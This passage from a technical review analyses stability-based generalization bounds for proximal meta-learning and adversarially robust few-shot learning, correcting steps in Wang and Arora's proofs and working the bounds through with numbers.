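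Instead of two stability constants, Wang and Arora use one. Train once on the original tasks, which gives $w$, and once with a different sample in place of one task's, which gives $w'$. Then adapt $w$ to a support set $S$, and adapt $w'$ to a set $S'$ that differs from $S$ in one example. The meta-learner has *uniform meta-stability* $\bar\beta$ if

$$\big|\ell(u(w, S); z) - \ell(u(w', S'); z)\big| \le \bar\beta$$

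for all such replacements and every test point $z$.

### How far one task and one example can move the model

When the loss $\ell$ is convex in the parameters, a few inequalities are enough to find $\bar\beta$. We also assume that $\ell$ is *$G$-Lipschitz*, meaning that moving the parameters by a distance $r$ changes the loss by at most $Gr$, and that the learner adapts exactly rather than approximately through gradient steps.

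Consider first what happens when one example of the new task changes but $w$ stays the same. Let $u$ and $u'$ be the adapted models for $S$ and $S'$. Because of the penalty, a point at distance $r$ from the minimum of either objective has a value at least $\frac{\lambda}{2}r^2$ above that minimum. Applying this to both objectives and adding the results removes everything that they have in common. What remains is the difference between the two examples, each with weight $1/n$:

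$$\lambda\|u - u'\|^2 \le \frac{1}{n}\Big[\ell(u'; z_i) - \ell(u; z_i) + \ell(u; z') - \ell(u'; z')\Big] \le \frac{2G}{n}\|u - u'\|$$

Dividing by $\lambda\|u - u'\|$ shows that the adapted model moves by at most $2G/(\lambda n)$.

If the support set stays the same but the starting point moves from $w$ to $w'$, the same two inequalities give

$$\lambda\|u - u'\|^2 \le \lambda\,(u - u')\cdot(w - w'), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \|u - u'\| \le \|w - w'\|$$

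When the starting point shifts, the adapted model moves at most as far. Wang and Arora claim that adaptation halves the shift, but their proof uses $\lambda r^2$ where the penalty guarantees only $\frac{\lambda}{2}r^2$. The claim fails for a constant loss, because the adapted model then equals the starting point and moves exactly as far.

It remains to find how far one training task can move $w$. Replacing its whole sample changes all $n$ examples, which moves that task's $u_j$ by at most $2G/\lambda$. The average over $m$ tasks moves by at most $2G/(\lambda m)$, and the update of $w$ passes on a fraction $\gamma\lambda$ of this. Each round therefore adds at most $2\gamma G/m$ to the distance between $w$ and $w'$, and $T$ rounds add at most $2\gamma TG/m$. If $\gamma \le 1/(\lambda T)$, the total is at most $2G/(\lambda m)$, and

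$$\|u - u'\| \le \frac{2G}{\lambda m} + \frac{2G}{\lambda n}, \qquad \bar\beta \le \frac{2G^2}{\lambda m} + \frac{2G^2}{\lambda n}$$

For exact adaptation, Wang and Arora allow any $\gamma$ up to $1/\lambda$, however many rounds follow. Without the halving, this no longer works. Suppose all tasks but one have a constant loss, the remaining task's loss has slope $G$ in some direction, and the loss of the task that replaces it has slope $G$ in the opposite direction. The two versions of $w$ then move apart by $2\gamma G/m$ in every round until they reach the edge of the allowed set. The smaller step size avoids this. Wang and Arora already require it when the learner adapts by gradient descent, with a cap of the same form but a larger constant.

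The derivation also covers smooth, bounded losses with no stated slope limit. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most $H$ and the loss lies between 0 and $M$, the slope is at most $\sqrt{2HM}$, so $2HM$ replaces $G^2$.

With $G = \lambda = 1$, 1,000 training tasks and 25 examples per task, the cap on $\bar\beta$ is $0.002 + 0.08$. Almost all of it comes from having so few examples of the new task. A larger $\lambda$ would lower the cap, but it would also limit how much the model can learn from the new task, because the adapted model always stays within $G/\lambda$ of $w$.

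Convexity is a serious restriction. It holds when adaptation changes only a linear last layer under a standard loss, but not when adaptation changes a whole network, as in MAML. Wang and Arora extend the analysis to weakly convex, non-smooth losses, which adds a term that depends on $\eta$, and use that version for adversarial inputs.

### A learner that ignores its data

Wang and Arora's main theorem (Theorem 3.1) turns $\bar\beta$ into a bound on the transfer risk. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, and up to a constant factor in the added terms,

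$$R(w) \lesssim \hat R(w) + \bar\beta\,\log(mn)\log(1/\delta) + M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{mn}}$$

The last term of this bound has $mn$ under the root instead of the $m$ in Maurer's bound, as if the learner had seen $mn$ independent examples. If that were right, more examples per task could make up for a small number of tasks.

A perfectly stable learner can still perform poorly on new tasks. Suppose every task asks for yes-or-no labels, and the correct answer is always yes in half of the tasks and always no in the other half. A learner that ignores its data and always answers yes has $\bar\beta = 0$, because replacing any of the data cannot change its output. Its loss is 0 on every example of a "yes" task and 1 on every example of a "no" task, so its transfer risk is exactly 0.5.

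Its average loss on the training tasks is the share of "no" tasks among them. For $m = 100$, this share has a standard deviation of 0.05, and it is 0.45 or lower in about 18% of cases. More examples per task make no difference, since they add no information beyond the first. But with $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term of the theorem is about 0.0017 before the constant factor. No fixed constant makes this term large enough for every $n$, because the term goes to zero as $n$ grows while the standard deviation stays at 0.05.

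The general formula for a fixed model shows when the term would be right. Let $L(D)$ be the model's expected loss on task $D$ and $v(D)$ the variance of its loss within that task. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat R\big) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(L(D))}{m} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[v(D)]}{mn}$$

Only the within-task part shrinks as $n$ grows. A term of order $1/\sqrt{mn}$ is enough if all tasks are equally hard for the model, which is rare in practice.

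The counterexample is not in Wang and Arora's paper, but it shows which step of the proof fails. The proof relies on an inequality for sums (Theorem B.3), with one term for each of the $mn$ training examples. In Equation (2), the paper applies McDiarmid's inequality as though each term had its own independent source of randomness, and concludes that the sum has a typical size of at most $4\sqrt{2}\,M\sqrt{mn}$. But all $n$ terms of a task depend on the same sample. For the learner that always answers yes, they all equal $+\frac12$ in a "yes" task and $-\frac12$ in a "no" task. The sum therefore has a standard deviation of $n\sqrt{m}/2$. With 100 tasks and 10,000 examples each, that is 50,000, while the inequality allows at most 5,657.

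The argument can be repaired by accounting for all $n$ terms that can change when one task's sample is replaced. McDiarmid's inequality then gives a deviation of order $nM\sqrt{m}$ for the sum, and dividing by $mn$ gives a sampling term of order $M/\sqrt{m}$.

A safe bound already appears in the same paper, as Theorem 2.2. It keeps Maurer's two constants and treats each task's sample as one data point:

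$$R(w) \lesssim \hat R(w) + \beta'\log(m)\log(1/\delta) + M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{m}} + \beta$$

This improves on Maurer's bound, which multiplies $\beta'$ by about $\sqrt{m}$ instead of $\log m$. The derivation above gives $\beta' \le 2G^2/(\lambda m)$ and $\beta \le 2G^2/(\lambda n)$, so the gap is of order $1/\sqrt{m} + 1/n$, up to logarithms and constants. Wang and Arora present their theorem as an improvement on this rate, but this is the rate to use for a guarantee that holds with high probability over all task distributions. It also agrees with the result of Guan, Liu and Lu that $1/\sqrt{m}$ is nearly optimal when training uses separate query sets.

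Faster rates are possible under further assumptions about the tasks. In 2021, Guan and Lu assumed that the tasks are related in a specific sense and obtained a gap of order $\sqrt{C/(mn)}$, where $C$ measures the size of the set of models. In 2023, Riou and colleagues obtained a rate of $1/m + 1/n$ under an extended Bernstein condition, which limits how much losses may vary relative to their average.

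The number $m$ counts independently drawn tasks. All miniImageNet training tasks reuse the same 64 classes, so the number of tasks overstates how well a learner has sampled the task distribution.

### The sine-wave experiment

Wang and Arora tested their rate on a small regression problem. Each task is to fit a curve $y = a\sin(x + b)$ from a few points with $x$ between −5 and 5, where $a$ is drawn uniformly from −5 to 5 and $b$ from 0 to $\pi$. The model is a two-layer network of width 40. After 100 rounds of meta-training, they measured the squared error on 1,000 new tasks, each with 200 test points.

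They varied $m$ from 10 to 5,000 with ten points per task, then $n$ from 5 to 1,000 with 1,000 tasks, and finally both together. In all three series, the gap and the transfer risk fell as the numbers grew, and the gap fell at about the rate $1/m + 1/n + 1/\sqrt{mn}$.

This agrees with the theorem but is a weak test of its last term, which concerns how much the gap varies between draws of training tasks. On these tasks, a model that always predicts zero has a squared error of about $a^2/2$. This error has a standard deviation of about 3.7 across tasks, because some curves are nearly flat and others reach 5. The model's average error over 100 training tasks therefore typically differs from its expected error on a new task by about 0.37, even if every task has a million points.

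The experiment also does not meet the theory's conditions. The network's loss is not convex, and the step size $\gamma$ was 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $T = 100$, the requirement $\gamma \le 1/(\lambda T)$ allows at most 0.02.

### The bound on the average gap

Wang and Arora's bound on the expected gap does not depend on the faulty step:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(w) - \hat R(w)\big] \le \bar\beta$$

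The proof replaces a task and an example at the same time. It starts with a training task $j$ and one of its examples, $z$. It replaces the task's sample with a sample from a freshly drawn task and meta-trains on the result to get $w'$, so task $j$ is new to $w'$. It then adapts $w'$ to the sample of task $j$, with another example of that task in place of $z$. Now $z$ is new as well, so the expected loss at $z$ equals the expected transfer risk. Without the two replacements, it equals the expected training loss. The two cases differ in one task and one example, and $\bar\beta$ bounds the difference between the two expected losses.

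The replacement sample has to come from a new task. Wang and Arora draw it from task $j$ itself, so $w'$ has still been trained on that task and their argument is about performance on a familiar task. The cap on $\bar\beta$ derived above still applies after this is corrected, because it holds for any replacement sample.

For the learner that always answers yes, the bound correctly gives an average gap of at most zero. Its training loss underestimates its loss on new tasks in some draws and overestimates it in others, and these errors cancel on average. With exact adaptation and $\gamma \le 1/(\lambda T)$, the expected gap of proximal meta-learning is at most $2G^2/(\lambda m) + 2G^2/(\lambda n)$, with no term of order $1/\sqrt{m}$. This bound applies to the average gap over many meta-training runs on independent sets of tasks, but it does not limit the gap in a single run.

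### Choosing the strength of the penalty

A small gap is worth little if the training loss is high. A learner with an enormous $\lambda$ barely adapts, so it is very stable and may be useless. The *excess transfer risk* takes both problems into account. Let $u^*_D$ be the best model for task $D$, and let $R^* = \mathbb{E}_{D\sim\mu}[L(u^*_D, D)]$ be the average loss of a learner that always finds it. Then

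$$R(w) - R^* = \underbrace{R(w) - \hat R(w)}_{\text{generalization gap}} + \underbrace{\hat R(w) - R^*}_{\text{optimisation and approximation error}}$$

Wang and Arora split the second part further by comparing the adapted models with the best models for the training samples, but two parts are enough to show the effect of $\lambda$.

Suppose that meta-training has found a good common starting point $w^*$, and let $\sigma^2$ be the average squared distance from $w^*$ to the best model for each task. Adaptation minimizes the sum of the training loss and a penalty for distance from $w^*$. The best model $u^*_D$ is always an option, with penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|u^*_D - w^*\|^2$, so adaptation selects a different model only if that gives a lower sum. The penalty therefore raises the training loss above $R^*$ by at most $\lambda\sigma^2/2$ on average. The parameter $\sigma$ measures how much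 the tasks differ in their best models, and it is zero if one model suits them all.

Leaving out constant factors, as Wang and Arora do, the terms that depend on $\lambda$ and the examples of the new task are

$$\frac{G^2}{\lambda n} + \lambda\sigma^2$$

The first term falls as $\lambda$ grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

$$\lambda = \frac{G}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{where the sum is} \qquad \frac{2G\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

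(Keeping the constants doubles the best $\lambda$ but leaves the smallest sum unchanged.) For $G = 1$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and 25 examples, the best $\lambda$ is 0.4 and the sum is 0.2. With 100 examples, both halve, to 0.2 and 0.1. The penalty can be weaker with more examples because together they are more reliable. It should also be weaker when tasks vary more, because the best models then lie further from any common starting point.

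In practice nobody knows $\sigma$ beforehand. Setting $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{n}$ doesn't require $\sigma$ and keeps the same dependence on $n$, but the sum becomes $(G^2 + \sigma^2)/\sqrt{n}$, which is never smaller than $2G\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. A developer can also try several values of $\lambda$ on validation tasks.

### What it costs to find the starting point

The calculation assumed that meta-training reaches the best starting point, $w^*$, but with $\gamma = 1/(\lambda T)$ it may not. Every adapted model lies within $G/\lambda$ of $w$, so one round moves $w$ by at most $\gamma G$, and $T$ rounds move it by at most $G/\lambda$. If $w^*$ is further from zero than that, meta-training never reaches it, however large $T$ is. Wang and Arora's claim that the distance to $w^*$ shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows therefore cannot hold in general.

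A larger total step $\gamma T$ lets $w$ travel further but makes it depend more on each training task. Let $\rho$ be the distance from the initial $w$ to $w^*$. The standard guarantee for gradient descent on a convex function says that, for $\gamma \le 1/\lambda$, the penalised training loss ends at most $\rho^2/(2\gamma T)$ above its value at $w^*$. Together with the part of $\bar\beta$ that comes from replacing a task, the cost of finding the starting point is at most

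$$\frac{2\gamma TG^2}{m} + \frac{\rho^2}{2\gamma T}$$

At $\gamma T = 1/\lambda$, the second term equals $\lambda\rho^2/2$. If $w^*$ is the average of the tasks' best models, this is exactly what the penalty would have cost extra had $w$ never moved, so the bound shows no benefit from meta-training at that step size. The best choice is $\gamma T = \rho\sqrt{m}/(2G)$, which makes the two terms equal. Adding the cost of adaptation, with the best $\lambda$, gives

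$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(w)\big] - R^* \le \frac{2G\rho}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{2G\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Wang and Arora cite a 2019 result by Denevi and colleagues for linear models trained on tasks one after another. It also has one term that falls with $\sqrt{m}$ and another that grows with the differences between tasks and falls with $\sqrt{n}$.

If a learner skips meta-training and adapts from its initial point, its bound has no first term, but its best models lie further from that point. The bound is then $2G\sqrt{\rho^2 + \sigma^2}/\sqrt{n}$. With $G = 1$, $\rho = 2$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $n = 25$ examples, the bound is 0.82 without meta-training and $0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24$ with 10,000 independent training tasks. More training tasks could remove at most the 0.04, because the other 0.20 depends on how similar the tasks are and how many labelled examples the new task provides.

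## What changes in the bound when inputs are attacked?

When inputs are attacked, the robust loss replaces the ordinary loss, so a stability bound still applies only if the robust loss has the properties the bound requires. These properties concern how the loss depends on the parameters $u$: the slope limit $G$, the limit $H$ on how fast the gradient changes (which makes a loss *$H$-smooth*), and convexity, which means the slope never decreases along any straight line.

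The robust loss $\tilde\ell$ is the largest ordinary loss over the inputs in $B(x)$. Wang and Arora show in Proposition 5.2 that if the ordinary loss is $G$-Lipschitz for every allowed input, so is the robust loss. They also show that if the ordinary loss is $H$-smooth, the robust loss need not be smooth but is *$H$-weakly convex*, which means that adding $\frac{H}{2}\|u\|^2$ makes it convex.

### Slope, kinks and curvature

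For the slope, take two models $u_1$ and $u_2$, and let $x'_1$ be the worst input for $u_1$. The worst input for $u_2$ is at least as bad for $u_2$ as $x'_1$, so $\tilde\ell(u_2) \ge \ell(u_2; x'_1)$ and

$$\tilde\ell(u_1) - \tilde\ell(u_2) \le \ell(u_1; x'_1) - \ell(u_2; x'_1) \le G\|u_1 - u_2\|$$

Exchanging the two models gives the same limit in the other direction.

One-dimensional regression shows how smoothness fails. Let the model predict $ux$ and pay the squared loss $(ux - y)^2$. An attacker who can shift $x$ by $\epsilon$ can shift the prediction by $\epsilon|u|$, and will push it away from $y$:

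$$\tilde\ell(u) = \big(|ux - y| + \epsilon|u|\big)^2$$

When $x = y = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the worst input is 1.1 for negative $u$ and 0.9 for small positive $u$. The loss is therefore $(1 - 1.1u)^2$ to the left of $u = 0$ and $(1 - 0.9u)^2$ just to the right. At $u = 0$ its slope jumps from −2.2 to −1.8, a change of 0.4, or $4\epsilon|y|$ in general. Because of this jump, no finite $H$ can bound the slope's rate of change.

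The robust loss is lowest at another kink, $u = 1$, where the slope jumps from −0.18 to 0.22. Gradient descent with a fixed step size can't settle there, because the slope does not shrink as the model approaches the minimum.

For the curvature, note that the gradient of an $H$-smooth loss can fall at a rate of at most $H$. Adding $\frac{H}{2}\|u\|^2$ makes up for this, so $\ell(u; x', y) + \frac{H}{2}\|u\|^2$ is convex for every $x'$. The added part does not depend on $x'$ and can move inside the maximum:

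$$\tilde\ell(u; x, y) + \frac{H}{2}\|u\|^2 = \max_{x' \in B(x)} \Big[\ell(u; x', y) + \frac{H}{2}\|u\|^2\Big]$$

The maximum of several convex functions is convex, which completes the proof. By the same reasoning, the robust loss is convex in $u$ whenever the ordinary loss is. This covers a learner that adapts only a linear last layer under a standard loss. Even if the attack badly distorts the features, the input to the last layer is still a feature vector.

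### How a kink separates two models

A stability argument compares two training runs whose data differ in one example. If the loss is convex and smooth and the step size is small enough, a gradient step on an example that both runs share never moves the two models further apart. If the loss has a kink, the step can move them apart. In the regression example, suppose one model is just to the left of $u = 0$ and the other is just to the right. A step of size $\eta$ moves the left one by $2.2\eta$ and the right one by $1.8\eta$, so two nearly identical models end up $0.4\eta$ apart.

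One way to bound this effect uses only the maximum gradient length $G$. The two gradients differ by at most $2G$. For a convex loss, the squared distance between the models therefore grows by at most $4\eta^2G^2$ per step, so after $K$ steps the distance is at most $2\eta G\sqrt{K}$.

Another bound uses the size of the attack. Suppose that the gradient with respect to $u$ changes by at most $C$ per unit of distance the input moves. A step on the same attacked input would not move the two models further apart. Their attacked inputs can differ, but by at most $2\epsilon$, so each step adds at most $2\eta C\epsilon$ to the distance between the models. In the regression example, $C = 2$ at $u = 0$, which gives exactly the $0.4\eta$ above.

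### Adversarial training on a single task

Research on ordinary classifiers reached these limits before anyone applied them to meta-learning. Xing, Song and Cheng studied the stability of adversarial training in 2021, and a 2022 paper by Xiao, Fan and colleagues expressed the damage in terms of $\epsilon$. Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, give an explicit version for convex losses. Their theorem concerns a network of agents that train on their own data and exchange parameters. For a single agent with $n$ examples that takes $T$ steps of size $\alpha$, it limits the average gap to

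$$2G\alpha T\Big(C\epsilon + \frac{G}{n}\Big)$$

Both parts of the bound follow from the step-by-step argument. Every step can add $2\alpha C\epsilon$ to the distance between the models because of the kinks. On average, one step in $n$ uses the replaced example, and that step can add $2\alpha G$. The factor $G$ in front converts the distance into a difference in loss.

More data shrinks only the $1/n$ term. If $G = C$ and $\epsilon = 8/255$, the attack term, which contains $\epsilon$, is larger once there are 32 examples. For non-convex losses, the 2022 bound is of order $T^q\epsilon + T^q/n$ with $q$ between 0 and 1, and the $\epsilon$ term also remains however large $n$ is.

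Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, connect this part of the bound with *robust overfitting*, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but starts to fall on new ones. It may also explain the conflicting results for whole-class training. The connection is plausible because both the bound and the overfitting grow with training time, but the timing does not fit well. In their experiments, robust test accuracy starts to fall around epoch 100 of 200, just when the learning rate drops to a tenth of its previous value. In the convex bound, instability builds up in proportion to the step size, so it should grow more slowly from that point.

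An upper bound that stays large also doesn't prove that the gap stays large. Hosseini and colleagues tested their bound with logistic regression on artificial data with 200 features, using ten agents with ten examples each. The robust gap grew with $\epsilon$ and with $T$, as predicted. They kept the number of examples fixed, so the experiment doesn't test whether the attack part persists as data accumulate.

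### An algorithm that removes the attack part

Xiao and colleagues designed a training method for a single task whose bound has no part with $\epsilon$. They call it ME-A, after the Moreau envelope, a standard tool for smoothing functions with kinks. In the notation used here, it keeps a trained model $u$ and a slowly moving centre $w$:

1. Lower the robust loss plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|u - w\|^2$ by changing $u$, using an ordinary method such as stochastic gradient descent.
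2. Move the centre towards the result: $w \leftarrow w + \gamma\lambda(u - w)$.
3. Repeat.

This is proximal meta-learning with one training task. It works because neither step needs the robust loss to be smooth. The penalty gives the first problem a single minimum, which moves by at most $2G/(\lambda n)$ when one example changes. The second step is gradient descent on the lowest penalised loss as a function of $w$, which is smooth even when the robust loss is not. For weakly convex losses, $\lambda$ must exceed the weak-convexity constant and $\gamma$ must shrink over time. The gap is then of order $T^q/n$, the same order that Hardt, Recht and Singer showed for ordinary training on smooth losses.

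The guarantee requires the first step to come within a distance of order $1/(\lambda n)$ of the minimum. When the loss has kinks, this takes on the order of $n^2$ gradient steps, and Xiao and colleagues state that no method can do better on such problems. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so $n^2$ is 2.5 billion. In practice, they run one pass through the data before each move of the centre. This takes no more computation than ordinary training, but the guarantee no longer applies.

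They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and measured its robust accuracy with AutoAttack. For the rows with extra images, they added seven unlabelled photographs for every three labelled ones and used a model to assign the missing labels.

| Training loss | Ordinary training | ME-A |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked images | 50.80% | 51.66% |
| Attacked images, extra images | 58.41% | 59.14% |
| TRADES | 51.91% | 55.23% |
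| TRADES, extra images | 59.45% | 62.76% |

ME-A adds about one point with the usual adversarial loss and about three with TRADES, while extra images add 7.5 points in every case. One would expect the opposite from the bound, since its attack part is by far the larger at this number of images. Simple weight averaging, the limit of ME-A as $\lambda$ goes to zero, reaches similar robust accuracy but has no guarantee. Subramanya and Pirsiavash likewise gained about three points from averaging the weights of their few-shot extractor.

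A small test on artificial data is harder to interpret. Xiao and colleagues fitted the centre of a ten-dimensional normal distribution with an absolute-value loss, and report that the generalization gap under ordinary training does not approach zero even with 100,000 samples. At that sample size, the average loss of a fixed model near the centre differs from its expected loss by only about 0.006, and the difference is similarly small for all nearby models at once. The experiment therefore probably measured something else.

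### Newer bounds for single tasks

In the benchmark *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 models and seven data sets. They found that adversarial training protects better against worst-case changes than training on random changes does, but has a larger generalization gap. They also derived a stability bound from the 2022 analysis. As $n$ grows, the bound approaches a value that is proportional to $T$ and stays positive even when the attacker can change nothing. If the constants for slope and smoothness are all 1, this limit is $4/3$ after a single step. Without an attack, this is ordinary training on a smooth loss, for which the gap vanishes as $n$ grows. At least the part of the bound that remains without an attack therefore comes from the method of proof and can't explain robust overfitting.

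A different approach computes the stability of a particular training run instead of deriving it from $G$ and $H$. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, point out that formulas based on such constants give empty bounds even for small networks. Their method has three stages:

1. Carry intervals through every training step, so that they contain all parameters the run could reach if any one training example were replaced by any other. The width of the result limits $\beta$ for this data set.
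2. Repeat this for $k$ replaced examples, and discount each result by $e^{-bk}$, where $b$ is a small constant. The largest discounted value, $B$, takes similar data sets into account.
3. Multiply $B$ by a factor that covers the chance of having drawn an unusually favourable data set.

With probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the observed data, the average generalization gap is at most

$$B \exp\left(b\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}} + \frac{nb^2}{8}\right)$$

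With $b = 1/\sqrt{n}$ and 95% confidence, the factor is about 3.9 for any $n$. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker report bounds that are orders of magnitude tighter than other sound ones, including for classification heads trained on top of large language models. Such a head resembles the last layer that R2-D2 fits to a new task. However, the theorem covers a single task with replaced training examples. A version for few-shot learning under attack would also have to cover altered queries and the replacement of whole training tasks.

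### The bound for robust meta-learning

Wang and Arora describe their result, Corollary 5.3, as the first theoretical guarantee for adversarially robust meta-learning. The learner is proximal meta-learning with the robust loss in place of the ordinary one, and it adapts to each task by $K$ steps of gradient descent. If the loss is $H$-smooth and at most $M$, and if $\lambda > 2H$, $\eta \le 1/\lambda$ and $\gamma \le 1/(\lambda T)$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, up to constant factors,

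$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(w) \lesssim \hat R_{\mathrm{rob}}(w) + \Big(G^2\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\lambda}} + \frac{G^2}{\lambda m} + \frac{G^2}{\lambda n}\Big)\log(mn)\log\frac{1}{\delta} + M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{mn}}$$

Here $\hat R_{\mathrm{rob}}(w)$ is the average robust loss on the training tasks after adaptation, and $G^2$ can be taken as $2HM$. As in the case without an attack, the $1/m$ term bounds the influence of one training task, and the $1/n$ term bounds the influence of one example of the new task. The last term has the same error as before and should be of order $M/\sqrt{m}$.

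The term with $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$ is the price of the kinks. To see where it comes from, follow two runs of adaptation that start from the same $w$ and have drifted slightly apart because one example differs. Leave out the direct effect of that example, which belongs to the $1/n$ term, and let $d_k$ be the distance between the runs after $k$ steps. The penalty pulls both towards $w$ and shrinks the distance by a factor of $1 - \eta\lambda$. The gradients differ by at most $2G$, and weak convexity limits how strongly they can push the models apart. For $\lambda \ge 2H$, this gives

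$$d_{k+1}^2 \le (1 - \eta\lambda)^2 d_k^2 + 2\eta(1 - \eta\lambda)H d_k^2 + 4\eta^2G^2 \le (1 - \eta\lambda)\, d_k^2 + 4\eta^2G^2$$

The distance stops growing when the pull of the penalty balances the push of the kinks, at $\eta\lambda d^2 = 4\eta^2G^2$, or

$$d = 2G\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\lambda}}$$

Multiplying by $G$ turns this into a difference in loss. The drift also enters the outer loop, because $w$ moves towards the average of the $m$ adapted models, which could all drift in the same direction. Adding more tasks or examples does not reduce this term.

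Smaller steps reduce this term. Wang and Arora suggest $\eta = 1/(\lambda K)$, which makes it $G^2/(\lambda\sqrt{K})$. It falls to the size of the $1/n$ term only when $K$ is about $n^2$, which is as many steps as ME-A needs. For 25 examples that means 625 steps, whereas Goldblum and colleagues use ten for MAML. Wang and Arora also suggest making $K$ at least as large as the smaller of $m$ and $n$, but with 25 examples and $K = 25$, the term is still five times the $1/n$ term.

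Very small steps also prevent the learner from finishing its adaptation. For convex losses, Wang and Arora balance the two effects by choosing $\eta$ of order $1/(\lambda K^{2/3})$. The kink term is then of order $G^2/(\lambda K^{1/3})$, and reducing it to the order of the $1/n$ term takes about $n^3$ steps, or 15,625 for 25 examples.

The kink term disappears when the loss is convex and adaptation is exact. The derivation of $\bar\beta$ for exact adaptation used only convexity and the slope limit $G$, and the robust loss keeps both. The average robust gap is therefore at most $2G^2/(\lambda m) + 2G^2/(\lambda n)$, the same bound as for clean inputs.

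The corollary also keeps its kink term when $\epsilon = 0$, although the loss is then smooth. For convex losses, the argument based on the size of the attack avoids this. Each step shrinks the distance by a factor of $1 - \eta\lambda$ and adds at most $2\eta C\epsilon$, so the drift never exceeds $2C\epsilon/\lambda$. With $\eta = 1/(\lambda K)$, this limit is tighter than the one from the slope if $\epsilon < G/(C\sqrt{K})$. With ten steps, $\epsilon = 8/255$ and $G = C$, it is about ten times smaller. Assuming $G = C$ is optimistic for photographs, because $C$ has to cover the joint effect of changing every pixel at once.

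### The bound in numbers

Suppose that the loss is at most 1 and that $H = 0.5$, which gives $G^2 = 2HM = 1$. Take $\lambda = 2$, 1,000 training tasks, 25 examples per task and 95% confidence, and set all hidden constants to 1. The two logarithms are $\ln 25{,}000 \approx 10.1$ and $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$, so they multiply the stability terms by about 30. The $1/n$ term alone is $0.02 \times 30.3 \approx 0.61$. The $1/m$ term is 0.015, and the last term is 0.011 as printed or 0.055 after the correction. The kink term depends on the number of adaptation steps, with $\eta = 1/(\lambda K)$:

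| Steps $K$ | Kink term | Other terms, as printed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.80 | 0.63 | 5.43 |
| 25 | 3.03 | 0.63 | 3.67 |
| 625 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 1.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

A loss between 0 and 1 can't have a gap above 1, so the bound gives no information at 625 steps or fewer. The row for 10,000 steps looks better only because the calculation ignores the constants. In Wang and Arora's stability lemma, the $1/n$ term has a factor of 8, the $1/m$ term a factor of about 22 and the kink term a factor of about 24. The factor of 8 alone raises the $1/n$ term from 0.61 to 4.9, and changing the number of adaptation steps can't reduce it.

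The bound on the average gap does not have the logarithms. With the constants included and $K = 625$, it is 0.65, and the kink term contributes 0.47 of that.

Much of this weakness can be avoided if the loss is convex and the learner adapts exactly. Maurer's bound has no hidden constants and applies to any bounded loss, including a robust one. With the same $G$, $\lambda$, $m$, $n$ and $\delta$, the stability constants are $\beta' = 2G^2/(\lambda m) = 0.001$ and $\beta = 2G^2/(\lambda n) = 0.04$, and the gap is at most

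$$0.001 + (2 \cdot 1000 \cdot 0.001 + 1)\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2000}} + 0.04 \approx 0.16$$

This guarantee is usable and has no logarithm of $m$ or $n$. If the loss is only weakly convex, the penalised loss still has a single minimum as long as $\lambda > H$, and repeating the calculation for exact adaptation gives about 0.26. The corollary is therefore vacuous here because adaptation takes a limited number of steps on a loss with kinks and because the $1/n$ term is multiplied by two logarithms, not because of the attack. But these numbers assume 1,000 independent tasks and a slope limit of 1, and nobody has measured such a limit for the few-shot networks in the benchmark.

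### A small gap is not robustness

The budget $\epsilon$ affects the bound through $G$, $H$ and $M$, which must hold for every input the attacker can produce, and through the robust loss on the training tasks. It does not appear directly in the corollary. In the regression example, $H$ is $2x^2$, so an attack that can shift $x = 1$ by 0.1 raises $H$ from 2 to 2.42.

The training loss usually matters far more. If an attacker can force the maximum loss on every image, the robust loss is $M$ on both training tasks and new tasks, so the gap is zero. The robust gap is also limited for a learner that never trains on attacked images, because its adapted model is just as stable as before and the robust loss is $G$-Lipschitz. For convex losses and exact adaptation on clean data, the bound on the average robust gap is the same as with robust adaptation. A model can satisfy this bound with a robust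 accuracy of 0.00%, as long as it also fails on attacked images from its training tasks.

### Where the theorem departs from the methods in use

The condition $\lambda > 2H$ keeps the adapted model close to the shared one. Suppose a task's loss is a parabola with curvature $H$. Minimising the penalised loss moves the model a fraction $H/(H + \lambda)$ of the way from $w$ to the parabola's minimum, and this fraction is less than a third. Gradient descent with $\eta = 1/(\lambda K)$ and averaged iterates covers only about half that distance, so the learner goes at most about a sixth of the way, however many examples the task provides. In flatter directions the fraction is even smaller.

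The requirement that $\lambda$ must be at least $2H$ conflicts with the earlier advice to weaken the penalty as $n$ grows. Convex losses don't need this condition, so it need not restrict a learner that adapts only its last layer. When the whole network is adapted, $H$ is hard even to estimate, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge for their own condition on $\lambda$.

The corollary also requires the learner to adapt with the robust loss, which means adversarial training on the support set of every task, including new ones. Adversarial querying does not meet this requirement because it adapts on clean support images. Of the methods tested, the closest match is MAML with adversarial adaptation and attacks on both the support and query sets. It was as robust as adversarial querying on five-shot miniImageNet, so the corollary covers a kind of training that takes more computation but had no measured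 advantage in that test.

Part of the argument carries over to adversarial querying. With a smooth, convex loss and a proximal penalty, the objective for clean adaptation has no kinks, and the slope limit is enough to bound the effect of one support example on the robust loss. Separate query sets also remove the need for the $1/n$ term in a bound on the gap. The argument does not cover the outer loop, because Wang and Arora's learner moves $w$ towards the adapted models, whereas adversarial querying differentiates the robust query loss through the adaptation. That loss need not be weakly convex in $w$, even if the loss before adaptation is convex and smooth. Extending the argument would therefore require a separate proof that replacing one training task changes $w$ only a little.

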